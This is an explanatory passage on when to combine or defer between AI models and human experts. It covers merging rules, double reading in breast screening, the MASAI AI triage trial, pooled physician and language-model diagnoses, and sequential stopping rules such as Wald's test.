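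The simpler version of PLACO selects every expert whose value is above 1, whatever they charge. Values have a maximum, which anyone who is right at least two-thirds of the time on every label can reach. If all three of the clinic's readers are that accurate on both labels, they tie and the clinic pays for all three. A second version adds a budget, but it can't distinguish A from B or C when their values are the same.

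Mallela and colleagues tested PLACO with 5 to 15 simulated people, who were right between 30% and 90% of the time and charged random fees. The models were only about 57% and 43% accurate. PLACO predicted only 25% to 35% of people's answers correctly, yet its simpler version was about as accurate as a method that paid for everyone's answer before choosing a subset. This suggests its choice of people depended mainly on each person's known accuracy. The version with a budget was cheaper but less accurate.

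Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, instead use the model to narrow the options to a conformal set of plausible labels. Every expert makes a first guess, and the system discards guesses outside the set. It scores each remaining label by which experts chose it and how reliable they are on that label. The experts whose guesses support the highest-scoring label then choose again from the set, and their majority vote becomes the answer.

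With five experts and the DenseNet network as the model, this method classified 98.48% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. DenseNet alone was right on 96.29%, and a single expert on about 95.2%. The rule of Kerrigan and colleagues, which merges the model with one expert, was right on 97.81%, which is 0.67 points lower but with four fewer experts.

The method doesn't reduce fees either, since everyone has to make a first guess before the system decides whose opinion to use. Paat and Shen simulated the final choices from estimated confusion matrices, so their test doesn't show how real people would react to a shortened list. In the clinic, the list would rarely help because there are only two labels, so it would either include both and rule nothing out or include one and leave the expert nothing to decide.

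### Correcting an answer, or helping the expert first

For numerical answers, merging can take the form of a correction, as with the weather model that always forecasts too high. If $h$ is the system's own forecast and $M$ is the expert's, Montreuil and colleagues, in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, calculate the final forecast as

$$\hat{Y} = M + \Delta(M - h)$$

The system chooses the function $\Delta$ before it gets the expert's answer. Suppose the system forecasts 18 degrees and the expert says 24, but the expert's forecasts are usually 2 degrees too high. Subtracting the bias gives 22, and averaging that with the system's forecast gives 20. The function $\Delta(d) = -1 - 0.5d$ combines these two steps. The experiments used cubic functions, which can also make different adjustments for large and small disagreements.

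The system has to learn these corrections while it decides which experts to ask. Early corrections are poor and can make a useful expert seem not worth asking, so the system might stop asking too soon. To avoid this, it gives a bonus to experts it is still uncertain about and starts each new expert with a correction learned partly from the others.

On four series of data, the system had a lower total of squared error plus fees than seven methods that used answers unchanged. The total was 3.73 for weather data from Jena in Germany, against 4.02 for the best competing method. For Melbourne it was 4.49 against 4.61, and for Delhi 2.59 against 2.64. A competing router that learned the same corrections did equally well on three of the four series, so most of the gain probably came from the corrections and not from better choices of expert. As the Jena fee rose to 50 times its starting level, the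 system went from consulting an expert for 96% of forecasts to 0.1%, and its advantage over the best competing method shrank from 0.31 to 0.01.

A system can also give the expert information before they answer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose both one expert and what information to give them. The best choice has the lowest total of expected error, the expert's fee and the cost of the information. Suppose a reading costs the clinic 1 unit and retrieving the patient's earlier images costs 4. The figures below are invented and use the clinic's penalty of 100 for a wrong label.

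| Reader, for images with surgical scars | Error without earlier images | Total cost | Error with earlier images | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 21 | 10% | 15 |
| C | 15% | 16 | 14% | 19 |

Without earlier images, C is the better choice. But the images help A much more than they help C, so the clinic should send the case to A and include them. A router that chose the reader first and the information afterwards would choose C.

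Training a system to choose both an expert and whether to give that expert information is harder than it looks. One natural objective multiplies a term for the expert by a term for the information. Suppose the first expert has a loss of 0.10 without information and 0.90 with it, while the second has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without information. But with one common form of this objective, training favors the expert with the lower score, where the score is twice the square root of the product of the expert's two losses. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second scores 0.40, so the system learns to choose the second. The first expert's score is higher because it includes the 0.90 loss, even though the system would never choose to give that expert information.

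The paper's own method avoids this by estimating the cost of each expert-source pair. It uses one unaided expert as a reference and estimates how often each pair fails when the reference is right and when it is wrong. For example, the reference might be wrong on 20% of cases. A pair that fails on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong then fails on 20% of all cases (8% + 12%). The reference's result is known for every training case, so even cases without paid information contribute to the estimate.

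Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on FEVER, a collection of factual claims, with three language models as experts and retrieved passages as the information. At one price, its total cost was 0.576, versus 0.584 for the usual training on all pairs. In fraud detection, the figures were 0.253 and 0.258. These gains are small, and the researchers measured them on data they also used to choose settings.

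### Reasons to leave the expert's answer alone

Kerrigan and colleagues' rule, PLACO and the conformal-set method all assume some form of independence, and merging can do worse than deferring when the same cases are easy or hard for both the model and the expert. Suppose the model gives "recall" a 95% probability on each of 100 images and is right about 95 of them. Reader A is right 90% of the time overall, but these images are easy, so A correctly recalls all 95 and correctly clears 3 of the other 5. Deferring to A would leave 2 mistakes. The multiplication rule uses A's overall accuracy, so after a "clear" from A it still gives "recall" a 68% probability. It therefore recalls everyone, overruling A only on the 3 images where A caught the model's error, and makes 5 mistakes.

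The clinic could avoid this by estimating A's accuracy separately for images on which the model is confident, but that takes more data. Kerrigan and colleagues found fairly weak dependence between people and models in their two collections, and they note that the rule can choose the right label even when the errors aren't independent. But Steyvers and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between people's and networks' scores on the same kind of distorted photographs. The objection is also weaker against systems like CL2DC, which learn how to merge from examples, though they need enough of them.

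Merging also makes it less clear who is responsible for a decision. In the photograph example, the system answered "dog" although neither the person nor the model had chosen it. With the clinic's two labels, the decision always matches somebody's answer, but it can still contradict the reader who examined the image. If that reader cleared a patient whom the system then recalled, it would be unfair to hold the reader responsible for the recall. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that if people can't see how a system uses their answers, they may trust it less, lose autonomy and eventually stop engaging with the task. Disengagement would also undermine the method, because a confusion matrix estimated when readers were attentive would no longer describe them.

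Plain deferral is therefore a reasonable default for the clinic when it consults only one reader and asks only for a label. A good router would be as accurate as the merging rule, and a named reader would make the decision.

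## What does a second opinion add in medical practice?

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram, an X-ray used to look for breast cancer. In many European countries two people read it, and a consensus review follows if they disagree, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* explains. This *double reading* uses a fixed committee to screen millions of women, so its records show what a second opinion changes in practice.

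### Two readers and an arbitrator

In breast cancer screening in England, two readers decide separately whether to recall a woman for more tests. If they agree, their decision usually stands, and if they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 of the 46 centres in one large trial used a third reader to arbitrate, while the other 33 used a group of two or more. Some centres also arbitrated when both readers wanted a recall, to limit recalls. A single arbitrator who judges the image independently produces the same decision as a majority vote of three, but the centre needs the third reading only when the first two readers disagree, which happened for about 3.4% of women.

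*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) measured what the second reader contributed for 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration then brought the rate down to 4.08%, below the first reader's rate. The centres found 7,055 cancers, and the second reader alone had flagged 627 of them (8.9%), or about one additional cancer for every 1,280 second readings.

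The fall in recalls came from the arbitrators. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, either reader could recall a woman without the other's agreement. The second reader added 612 recalls, and 82 of them (13%) found a cancer, compared with 21% of the first reader's recalls. In a smaller study of 28,636 women, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, 5.6% of cases went to consensus or arbitration. Two readers found 11 more cancers than one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

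| What happens when the readers disagree | Recalls per 1,000 women, one reader → two | Cancers found per 1,000 women, one reader → two |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration (805,206 women) | 47.6 → 40.8 | 8.0 → 8.8 |
| Recall if either reader wants it (99,013 mammograms) | 29.6 → 35.8 | 6.2 → 7.0 |
| Consensus or arbitration (28,636 women) | 46.2 → 47.7 | 4.8 → 5.2 |

It is unclear how much the additional cancers matter. In the large English study, invasive cancers that only the second reader flagged were smaller than the others, averaging 14.2 millimetres against 16.7. The cancers that only the second reader flagged were also more often *ductal carcinoma in situ*, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts (30.5% against 22.0%). Early treatment may save some of these women's lives, but others may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

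### When the second reader can see the first answer

The theory of voting assumes that readers don't copy each other, but screening software often shows the second reader what the first one decided. Of the 43 English centres that Cooper and colleagues analysed, 23 showed the second reader the first reader's decision, 14 hid it, and six did both.

The records of 1,119,191 women suggest that second readers copy recalls but not clearances. If the first reader had cleared a woman at her first screening, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time, whether or not the first answer was visible. If the first reader had recalled her, the second reader did the same 74.7% of the time when the answer was visible and 69.8% of the time when it was hidden. Showing the answer therefore removed about one in six of the disagreements that would otherwise have followed a recall. An arbitrator would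 have reviewed those cases, but when both readers recall a woman, she usually goes straight to further tests.

The final recall rate was 3.96% in centres where the second reader couldn't see the first reader's answer, compared with 4.16% where they could, and slightly more of the recalled women had cancer (22.1% against 20.6%). The centres found cancer in almost the same share of all women, at 0.88% and 0.86%. Some of the difference in recalls probably reflects the centres themselves, because first readers, who have no earlier answer to copy, also recalled fewer women in the centres that hid the answer. But the six centres that used both methods showed a similar drop in recalls when they hid it.

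Hiding the first reader's answer from the second may matter more when nobody arbitrates their disagreements. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study without arbitration, in which screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's answer and 76% when they could. The blind readers also sent more women for biopsies that found no cancer.

### Pooling diagnoses that doctors made alone

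Researchers usually study larger committees by collecting diagnoses that doctors made alone and combining them afterwards in simulated groups. Wolf and colleagues did this in the mammogram study mentioned earlier. According to Radiology Business' *Collective intelligence*, their groups had 3 to 15 members, and all three pooling rules they tried did at least as well as the group's most accurate member.

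A 2016 follow-up by Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, found that a group of doctors beat its best member only if the members were similarly accurate. The study used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors, and tested both a majority vote and adopting the most confident doctor's answer. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, if the doctors' accuracy differed too much, pooling did worse than the best doctor alone, whatever the size of the group. These results match the earlier arithmetic for the clinic's readers.

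*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same for images of the lower spine. It recommends pooling readings when the accuracy of individual readers is unknown, because a pooled reading is at least more accurate than the average reader's.

These studies asked narrow questions with a few possible answers. General diagnoses are harder to pool because each doctor can name any disease and may list several. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians vs Individual Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) pooled diagnoses for 1,572 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise on each other's cases. The pooling rule gives one point to the first disease on each person's list, half a point to the second and a third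 of a point to the third, then adds up each disease's points.

Suppose one doctor lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, another lists the clot and then pneumonia, and a third lists a heart attack and then the clot. If a first choice earns 1 point and a second choice earns half a point, the clot gets 2 points, pneumonia 1.5 and the heart attack 1. The clot comes first although only one doctor ranked it first.

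Barnett and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. One person was right 62.5% of the time, a group of two 75.0%, a group of five 80.3% and a group of nine 85.6%. Part of this gain could come from groups producing longer lists than individuals. But groups of nine were still 19.7 percentage points ahead of individuals when each could give only one diagnosis.

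The comparison here is with a randomly chosen individual, so it shows that groups beat their average member, but not whether they beat their best one. The study partly addresses that question with 166 cases that were also answered by a specialist in the relevant field, such as a cardiologist for a heart problem. The specialists were right 66.3% of the time, hardly more often than people from other fields, who were right 63.9% of the time. Two non-specialists together reached 77.7%, and nine reached 85.5%.

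This result seems to count against routing, but a job title is only a rough guide to competence. The sample had only 54 specialists, and the margin of error on their accuracy was about 7 points either way. The cases were also already written up, so the specialists couldn't decide which questions to ask or which tests to order, as they can in practice.

Free-text answers are also hard to judge. One of the researchers decided whether each answer matched the right diagnosis. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* argues that this is slow and leaves room for disagreement about what counts as a match. Later work on the platform matches answers automatically, using a standard dictionary of medical terms.

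### Adding language models to the group

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used this automatic matching on 2,133 cases from the same platform. The study combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 and Mistral Large. It weighted each model's vote based on the model's accuracy on a separate set of cases, but gave all physicians the same weight because many had diagnosed only one or a few cases.

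A single physician's list of diagnoses contained the right one in 51% of cases, and a pooled list from five physicians contained it in 78%. The models' lists contained it in 46% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. Four of the five models outperformed the average physician, but adding one physician to any of them still improved its accuracy.

The improvement came from physicians and models making different errors. When a model's list left out the right diagnosis, a single physician's list included it 30% to 38% of the time, and a list from five physicians included it 55% to 65% of the time. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. Replacing one physician in a group with one of the two best models therefore improved the results.

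Physicians and models together outperformed the best model alone. Pooling only the models helped less. The five together did about as well as the best one when only the first diagnosis counted, but clearly better when any of the top five could be right. The study couldn't make the same comparison with the best physician because most physicians gave too few answers.

All five models date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. Physicians may have fewer mistakes to correct in the newer models, so the improvement probably wouldn't be the same size. Zöller and colleagues also expect smaller gains in ordinary practice, because the platform's editors may favour instructive cases over common, straightforward ones.

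### An AI score that chooses between one reader and two

The best evidence from practice comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, which tested whether an AI system could identify which mammograms need a second reader. An earlier English trial, CADET II, tested replacing the second reader on every mammogram with an older kind of computer aid. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* reports that one reader with the aid found about as many cancers as two readers (7.02 versus 7.06 per 1,000 women) but recalled more women (3.9% versus 3.4%).

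The MASAI trial tested using a second reader only for the mammograms that AI scored as riskiest. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

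The radiologists could also see the score while reading the images. For scores of 8 and above, they could switch on marks around suspicious areas after a first look without them. They were instructed to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

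| | With AI, one or two readers | Without AI, two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
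| Share of women without cancer not recalled | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller difference (6.1 against 5.1 cancers per 1,000), and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that it was not quite statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the AI system, or come to trust it more, as the trial went on.

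The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and its goal was to show that the AI group's rate was no more than 20% higher than the control group's. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal, but it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

These rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Unless the true difference in interval cancers is larger, most of the additional cancers would have gone unnoticed for at least two years. Some may have been dangerous tumours at an early stage, and others may never have caused trouble. The AI group had no more low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to lead to needless treatment, than the control group, but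 it had more low-grade invasive cancers (100 against 67).

The trial compares two complete systems, so it can't isolate the effect of choosing the number of readers case by case. Reducing the number of readings wouldn't by itself find more cancers, so the improvement more likely came from the AI's scores and marks, which gave every image a second opinion. A Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite supports this explanation. It gave AI support to two readers on every image and found a similar improvement, though it didn't reduce the number of readings and its comparison group came from earlier records. To measure what the triage contributed, a trial would need another group in which radiologists saw the same AI information but a second reader was assigned at random to 7% of images.

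MASAI also took place in one part of Sweden, with one brand of mammography machine and one AI system, and Swedish radiologists already recall few women. AI might save a different number of readings in a programme with different practices.

### Predicting which cases will divide doctors

A risk score is an indirect way to choose cases for a second reading, because an obvious tumour gets a high score even though one reader would be enough. Before MASAI began, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, had trained models to predict directly when doctors would disagree. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for damage caused by diabetes. The doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist for more than 20% of the images.

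Their main measure of disagreement is the chance that two grades drawn at random from those an image received are different:

$$U = 1 - \sum_l p_l^2$$

Here $p_l$ is the share of doctors who gave grade $l$. If two doctors give an image grade 1 and a third gives it grade 3, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and $U$ is 44%.

One way to predict this number is to train a classifier to predict the spread of grades and then apply the formula to its output. Raghu and colleagues proved that this overestimates disagreement when doctors have information that the model lacks. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have eyes that look identical in photographs, but their medical histories show that everyone in the first group is healthy and everyone in the second is ill. The doctors have read the histories, so they never disagree. The classifier is given only the photographs, so it assigns each answer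 a 50% chance, and the formula turns this into a high estimate of disagreement. A model trained directly on past disagreement would predict none.

In practice, the direct models' advantage was small. Given one image that had divided the doctors and one that hadn't, the best direct model scored the divisive image higher 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best two-step model.

Predicting disagreement is useful only if it also reveals where a doctor is likely to be wrong. Raghu and colleagues tested this on a small set of images that three doctors had graded separately before agreeing on a grade through discussion. The models ranked the images by how far individual doctors' grades were likely to be from the agreed one. The direct models' rankings were about as good as rankings based on five real doctors' grades, and the two-step models' were about as good as those based on four.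 A clinic could therefore roughly identify contentious images before paying anyone to read them. The study didn't test whether sending those images to a second doctor would improve diagnoses, and a model of this kind wouldn't flag an image on which all doctors make the same mistake.

### Who decides what the right diagnosis was

Pathologists provide an outside check on breast screening readers by examining tissue from women with suspicious findings. But few women whom both readers clear have a biopsy, so a cancer that both missed goes unrecorded until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it. The 8.9% of cancers that only the second reader flagged is a share of the cancers found, so it excludes those that both readers missed. MASAI's two-year follow-up provides some information about these missed cancers.

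The other right answers come from experts. On the Human Diagnosis Project, the person who wrote each case supplies the diagnosis and a board of medical professionals vets it. Raghu and colleagues used the three doctors' agreed grade. An answer key written by experts can favour committees over specialists, because a committee is more likely to share those experts' mistakes.

For example, suppose a panel of experts labels 1,000 of the clinic's images and gets 40 wrong. A specialist is wrong on 50, including 10 of those 40. A committee is wrong on 70, including 36 of those 40.

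| | True accuracy | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Committee | 93.0% | 96.2% |

In this invented example, the committee makes more mistakes than the specialist but appears more accurate, because the panel's labels count 36 of the committee's errors as correct and 30 of the specialist's correct answers as errors. No one has measured the size of this effect in the studies of pooled diagnoses. It matters most where a committee's lead over a good individual is only a few points, and it could hardly explain the 23-point gap that Barnett and colleagues found.

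### The missing comparison with a router

None of these studies compares a committee with a router that has learned who is good at which cases. Kurvers and colleagues compared groups with the member who was best overall, which doesn't account for members' specialities. Zöller and colleagues used the same weights for every case. MASAI's system chose how many radiologists would read an image, but not which ones. The specialists in Barnett and colleagues' study come closest to routing, but they were identified only by job title.

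The Human Diagnosis Project would be a poor place to train a router, since 36% of the 2,069 people in Barnett and colleagues' sample had solved only one case and 1% had solved more than 100. Breast screening programmes have far more data on each reader. In England, readers must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. But the English programme finds cancer in about 0.86% of women, so 5,000 mammograms would include only about 43 of the cancers it detects. If those were divided by kind of image, a router would have only a few of each kind from which to learn which cancers a particular reader tends to miss.

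## When is another opinion worth its price?

Another opinion is worth buying if the expected fall in the chance of an error, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the fee:

$$\alpha\,(e_{\text{now}} - e_{\text{after}}) > \beta$$

Here $e_{\text{now}}$ is the chance of a wrong decision if the system stops now, $e_{\text{after}}$ is the expected chance after it asks again, $\alpha$ is the cost of an error, and $\beta$ is the total extra fee.

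Suppose the clinic's three readers are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and each reading costs 2 units. A majority vote of the three is right 89.6% of the time, so adding two readers to the first cuts the error rate by 9.6 percentage points and costs 4 units. If a wrong label costs 100 units, the improvement is worth 9.6 units and the clinic should pay for it. If a wrong label costs 30 units, the improvement is worth only 2.88 units, less than the extra readings cost. The two extra readings break even when a wrong label costs about 42 units.

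The rule also limits what any opinion can be worth, because even a perfect reader can only remove errors the system would otherwise make. If the model is 99% sure that an image is clear and an error costs 100 units, a perfect reading is worth at most 1 unit. If missing a cancer costs 1,000 units, the same reading is worth up to 10. A screening programme may therefore sensibly pay for second readings even though nearly everyone it screens is healthy.

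Each additional pair of readers reduces errors by less than the one before. Going from three readers to five cuts the error rate by another 4.6 percentage points, and going from five to seven cuts it by 2.5. If each pair costs 4 units and each error costs 100, the clinic should stop at five readers.

### Asking in sequence

The clinic could ask two readers first and call in a third only if they disagree, as many screening programmes do with an arbitrator. This gives the same decision on every image as a majority vote of three. Two readers who are each right 80% of the time disagree on 32% of images, so the clinic would pay for 2.32 readings on average instead of three.

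The saving can make more opinions worthwhile. When an error costs 30 units, the improvement is worth 2.88 units. Asking all three experts at once is too expensive to justify that gain. Asking them in sequence is just worthwhile, because the clinic pays for an average of only 1.32 readings beyond the first, which cost 2.64 units.

The whole benefit comes from the third reading. When the first two readers agree, they are right 94% of the time and the third can't outvote them. When they disagree, which happens on 32% of images, the clinic has at best a 50% chance of choosing correctly, and the third reader raises that to 80%. This 30-point gain on 32% of images raises overall accuracy by 9.6 points.

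The second reading has no value by itself, since it either confirms the first answer or produces a tie. A system that evaluates only the next reading would therefore stop after one, even when an error costs 100. To find that the second reading is worth buying, it has to account for what it would do after a disagreement.

When readers share errors, a vote helps less, but the clinic also needs the third reader less often. If the three readers always give the same answer on a random half of the images, the vote gains only 4.8 points. The first two readers then disagree on only 16% of images, so the extra readings cost 2.32 units per image on average. They are worthwhile if an error costs more than about 48 units, compared with 83 if the clinic asks all three readers at once.

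The same method works for any fixed number of votes: the system stops once the remaining votes can't change the winner. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) applied this rule to repeated answers from small language models. With a limit of 16 answers per question, the rule skipped 28% to 30% of the answers without changing any result. A rule that guarantees the same result can't skip more than half the votes, because if more than half remain, they could all go to another answer and change the winner. Skipping more means accepting some chance of a different result.

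### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this during the Second World War, for testing military equipment. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, presented the method now known as the *sequential probability ratio test*. After each reading, the clinic would calculate how probable the answers so far are if the image needs a recall, and divide that by how probable they are if it doesn't. It recalls the person if this ratio reaches an upper threshold, clears them if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise asks another reader. If the clinic will tolerate wrongly recalling a share $a$ of healthy people and missing a share $b$ of sick ones, the thresholds are approximately

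$$\text{upper} = \frac{1-b}{a}, \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{b}{1-a}$$

With both limits at 6%, the thresholds are 15.7 and 1/15.7. A "recall" from a reader who is right 80% of the time multiplies the ratio by 4, and a "clear" divides it by 4. The clinic can stop as soon as one label leads by two votes, which puts the ratio at 16 or 1/16. With limits of 5%, the upper threshold is 19, so the clinic needs a lead of three votes. A three-vote lead for "recall" takes the ratio to 64, and the actual error rate is only 1.5%.

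The table compares these rules with fixed committees, assuming that the clinic can call on as many independent readers as it needs.

| Rule | Accuracy | Average readings | Expected cost if an error costs 100 | Expected cost if an error costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80% | 1 | 22.0 | 8.0 |
| Three at once | 89.6% | 3 | 16.4 | 9.1 |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 89.6% | 2.32 | 15.0 | 7.8 |
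| Five at once | 94.2% | 5 | 15.8 | 11.7 |
| Ask until one label leads by two | 94.1% | 2.94 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Ask until one label leads by three | 98.5% | 4.85 | 11.2 | 10.2 |

Waiting for a lead of two is almost as accurate as a committee of five, with about two fewer readings per image. According to Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same two error rates needs fewer observations on average than this one, whichever hypothesis is true. The test assumes that the answers are independent, so if readers share errors, a lead of two is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

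The required lead grows slowly as accuracy demands rise. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the same kind of rule for long tasks in which one wrong step ruins the result, and finds that the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each answer were independently right 80% of the time, a lead of 12 would give a 94% chance of getting all of a million two-way decisions right, using about 20 answers per decision.

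These thresholds are easy to use only if the clinic knows how accurate its readers are. *ConSol* (2025), which applies Wald's test to repeated answers from a language model, doesn't require that knowledge because it tests whether the most frequent answer is really more common than the runner-up. It compares an even split with a 60–40 one, so each vote for the leading answer multiplies the ratio by 1.2 and each vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 0.8. Reaching a threshold of 19 would then take 17 unanimous votes, compared with three for a clinic that knew its readers were right 80% of the time.

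### Buying another label from a crowd

Crowdsourcing platforms made these choices routine, because one more label costs only a few cents. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) asked when a project building a training set should buy another label for an item it already has, and when it should buy a new item. In one comparison, an item cost three times as much as a label, and each label was right 60% of the time. An item with five labels cost twice as much as an item with one, so a fixed budget bought half as many items. Even so, classifiers trained on the majority label did better than those trained on single labels on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other. Buying new items was better in another test, where labels were right 80% of the time, new items cost nothing beyond their labels, and the project had only 50 items.

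Buying extra labels only for doubtful items worked better still, but disagreement among an item's labels is a poor measure of that doubt. If each label is right 60% of the time, three identical labels are right only 77% of the time, whereas a split of 600 to 400 leaves almost no doubt that the majority is right. A system that always relabels the most divided items keeps buying labels for a few of them and never returns to items whose first labels were unanimous but wrong. Sheng and colleagues instead combined a statistical estimate of each label's uncertainty with the uncertainty of a model trained on the data. Classifiers trained on the resulting labels averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when the extra labels were spread evenly. The researchers created the wrong labels by flipping true ones at random, so no item was harder to label than another. In practice, extra labels may help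 less on items that confuse everybody.

Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012), in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, applied the break-even rule to real votes from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify photographs of galaxies. Their system predicts both the final answer and the next volunteer's vote. It collects another vote only if the expected *value of information*, meaning the improvement in the final result minus the cost of the vote, is positive.

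For some galaxies, even ten identical votes in a row would not have changed the system's prediction, so looking only a few votes ahead made each vote seem worthless, although a long series could be valuable. Kamar and colleagues therefore simulated 2,000 possible futures for each decision, up to the last vote the system might buy. On 1,000 galaxies with about 44 votes each, their best method matched the accuracy of using every vote with 47% of them. It reached 95% accuracy with 23%, or about ten votes per galaxy. When votes cost a lot compared with the reward for a right answer, no method did better than collecting no votes, because changing a prediction took too many of them.

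Those accuracy figures measure agreement with the crowd. A galaxy's "correct" class was the one that at least 80% of all its voters chose, or "undecidable" if no class reached 80%. Experts agree with the crowd's classifications more than 90% of the time, but where the crowd was wrong, extra votes would have improved the score without bringing the system closer to the galaxy's true class.

Projects also usually limit how many labels they will buy for one item. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) adapts Wald's test to such a limit and extends it to selecting the next worker. The best thresholds move closer together as the limit approaches, because fewer labels remain to provide strong evidence, and they meet at the last label. With a limit of three readers, the clinic's rule of waiting for a lead of two becomes the familiar practice of asking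 two readers and using a third to settle any disagreement. In one of the paper's tests, raising the limit from 5 labels to 20 increased accuracy from 85.7% to 97.7%, while the average number of labels rose from 5 to 14.5.

### What waiting costs

Asking in sequence saves fees but takes longer. Suppose every reading takes a day. If the clinic asks three readers at once, it has a decision after one day. If it asks two, and a third only when they disagree, the average wait is 1.32 days, and patients with disputed images wait two days. Asking in sequence saves 0.68 readings per image, worth 1.36 units, so it is cheaper only if a day's delay costs less than 4.25 units.

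The harm from waiting may grow faster than the wait itself. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its penalty for delay. If doubling the wait quadruples the penalty, the clinic should ask in sequence only when the penalty for the first day's delay is less than about 1.4 units.

The same paper proves that when each answer gives only weak evidence and the system must be very reliable, the best plan that fixes all its queries in advance costs four times as much as the best sequential plan. The paper also compares experts who differ in price and speed by dividing each expert's fee and waiting time by the evidence that an average answer provides. A reader who is right 70% of the time provides about 41% as much evidence as one who is right 80% of the time. If the stronger reader charges the clinic's fee of 2 units, the weaker reader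 would be a better buy only at a fee below about 0.8 units. A slow expert can produce a decision sooner than a fast one if the system needs fewer of the slow expert's answers. But the model treats every answer as independent evidence, even when the same expert answers twice, so it probably overstates what repeated questions can achieve.

Asking for opinions in small groups is a useful compromise. One label can lead by two only after an even number of readings, so a clinic that stops at a lead of two can request readings in pairs without wasting any. It still needs 2.94 readings on average, but the average wait falls from 2.94 days to 1.47. Li and Li found a similar trade-off with language models. Their stopping rule saved 26% to 37% of the time when the system requested answers one by one, and 10% to 22% when it requested them in groups of four. Requesting all 16 at once was faster still,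 but used every answer.

Sometimes the delay rules out a sequential approach. Armitage's example is a social policy whose effects can't be assessed for five years. A clinic would face the same problem if it had to decide while the patient was still in the room.

### Paying for the answers that train the system

The break-even rule requires estimates of each expert's accuracy, which also cost money. Suppose the clinic trained the router from the earlier example in the standard way, with all three readers labelling each of 10,000 images. At 4 units a reading, the labels would cost 120,000 units. That router saved 2 units per image compared with using the model alone, so it would have to handle 60,000 images before the savings covered the cost of the labels.

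In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) reduced this cost by asking at most one expert about each case. Their method starts with many possible routers and discards those that clearly do worse than the best one. For each training case, whose true label is known, it picks an expert at random. It is more likely to ask for that expert's opinion if the remaining routers differ on whether to send the expert the case. Answers that the method was unlikely to request count for more in training, which corrects for the uneven sampling.

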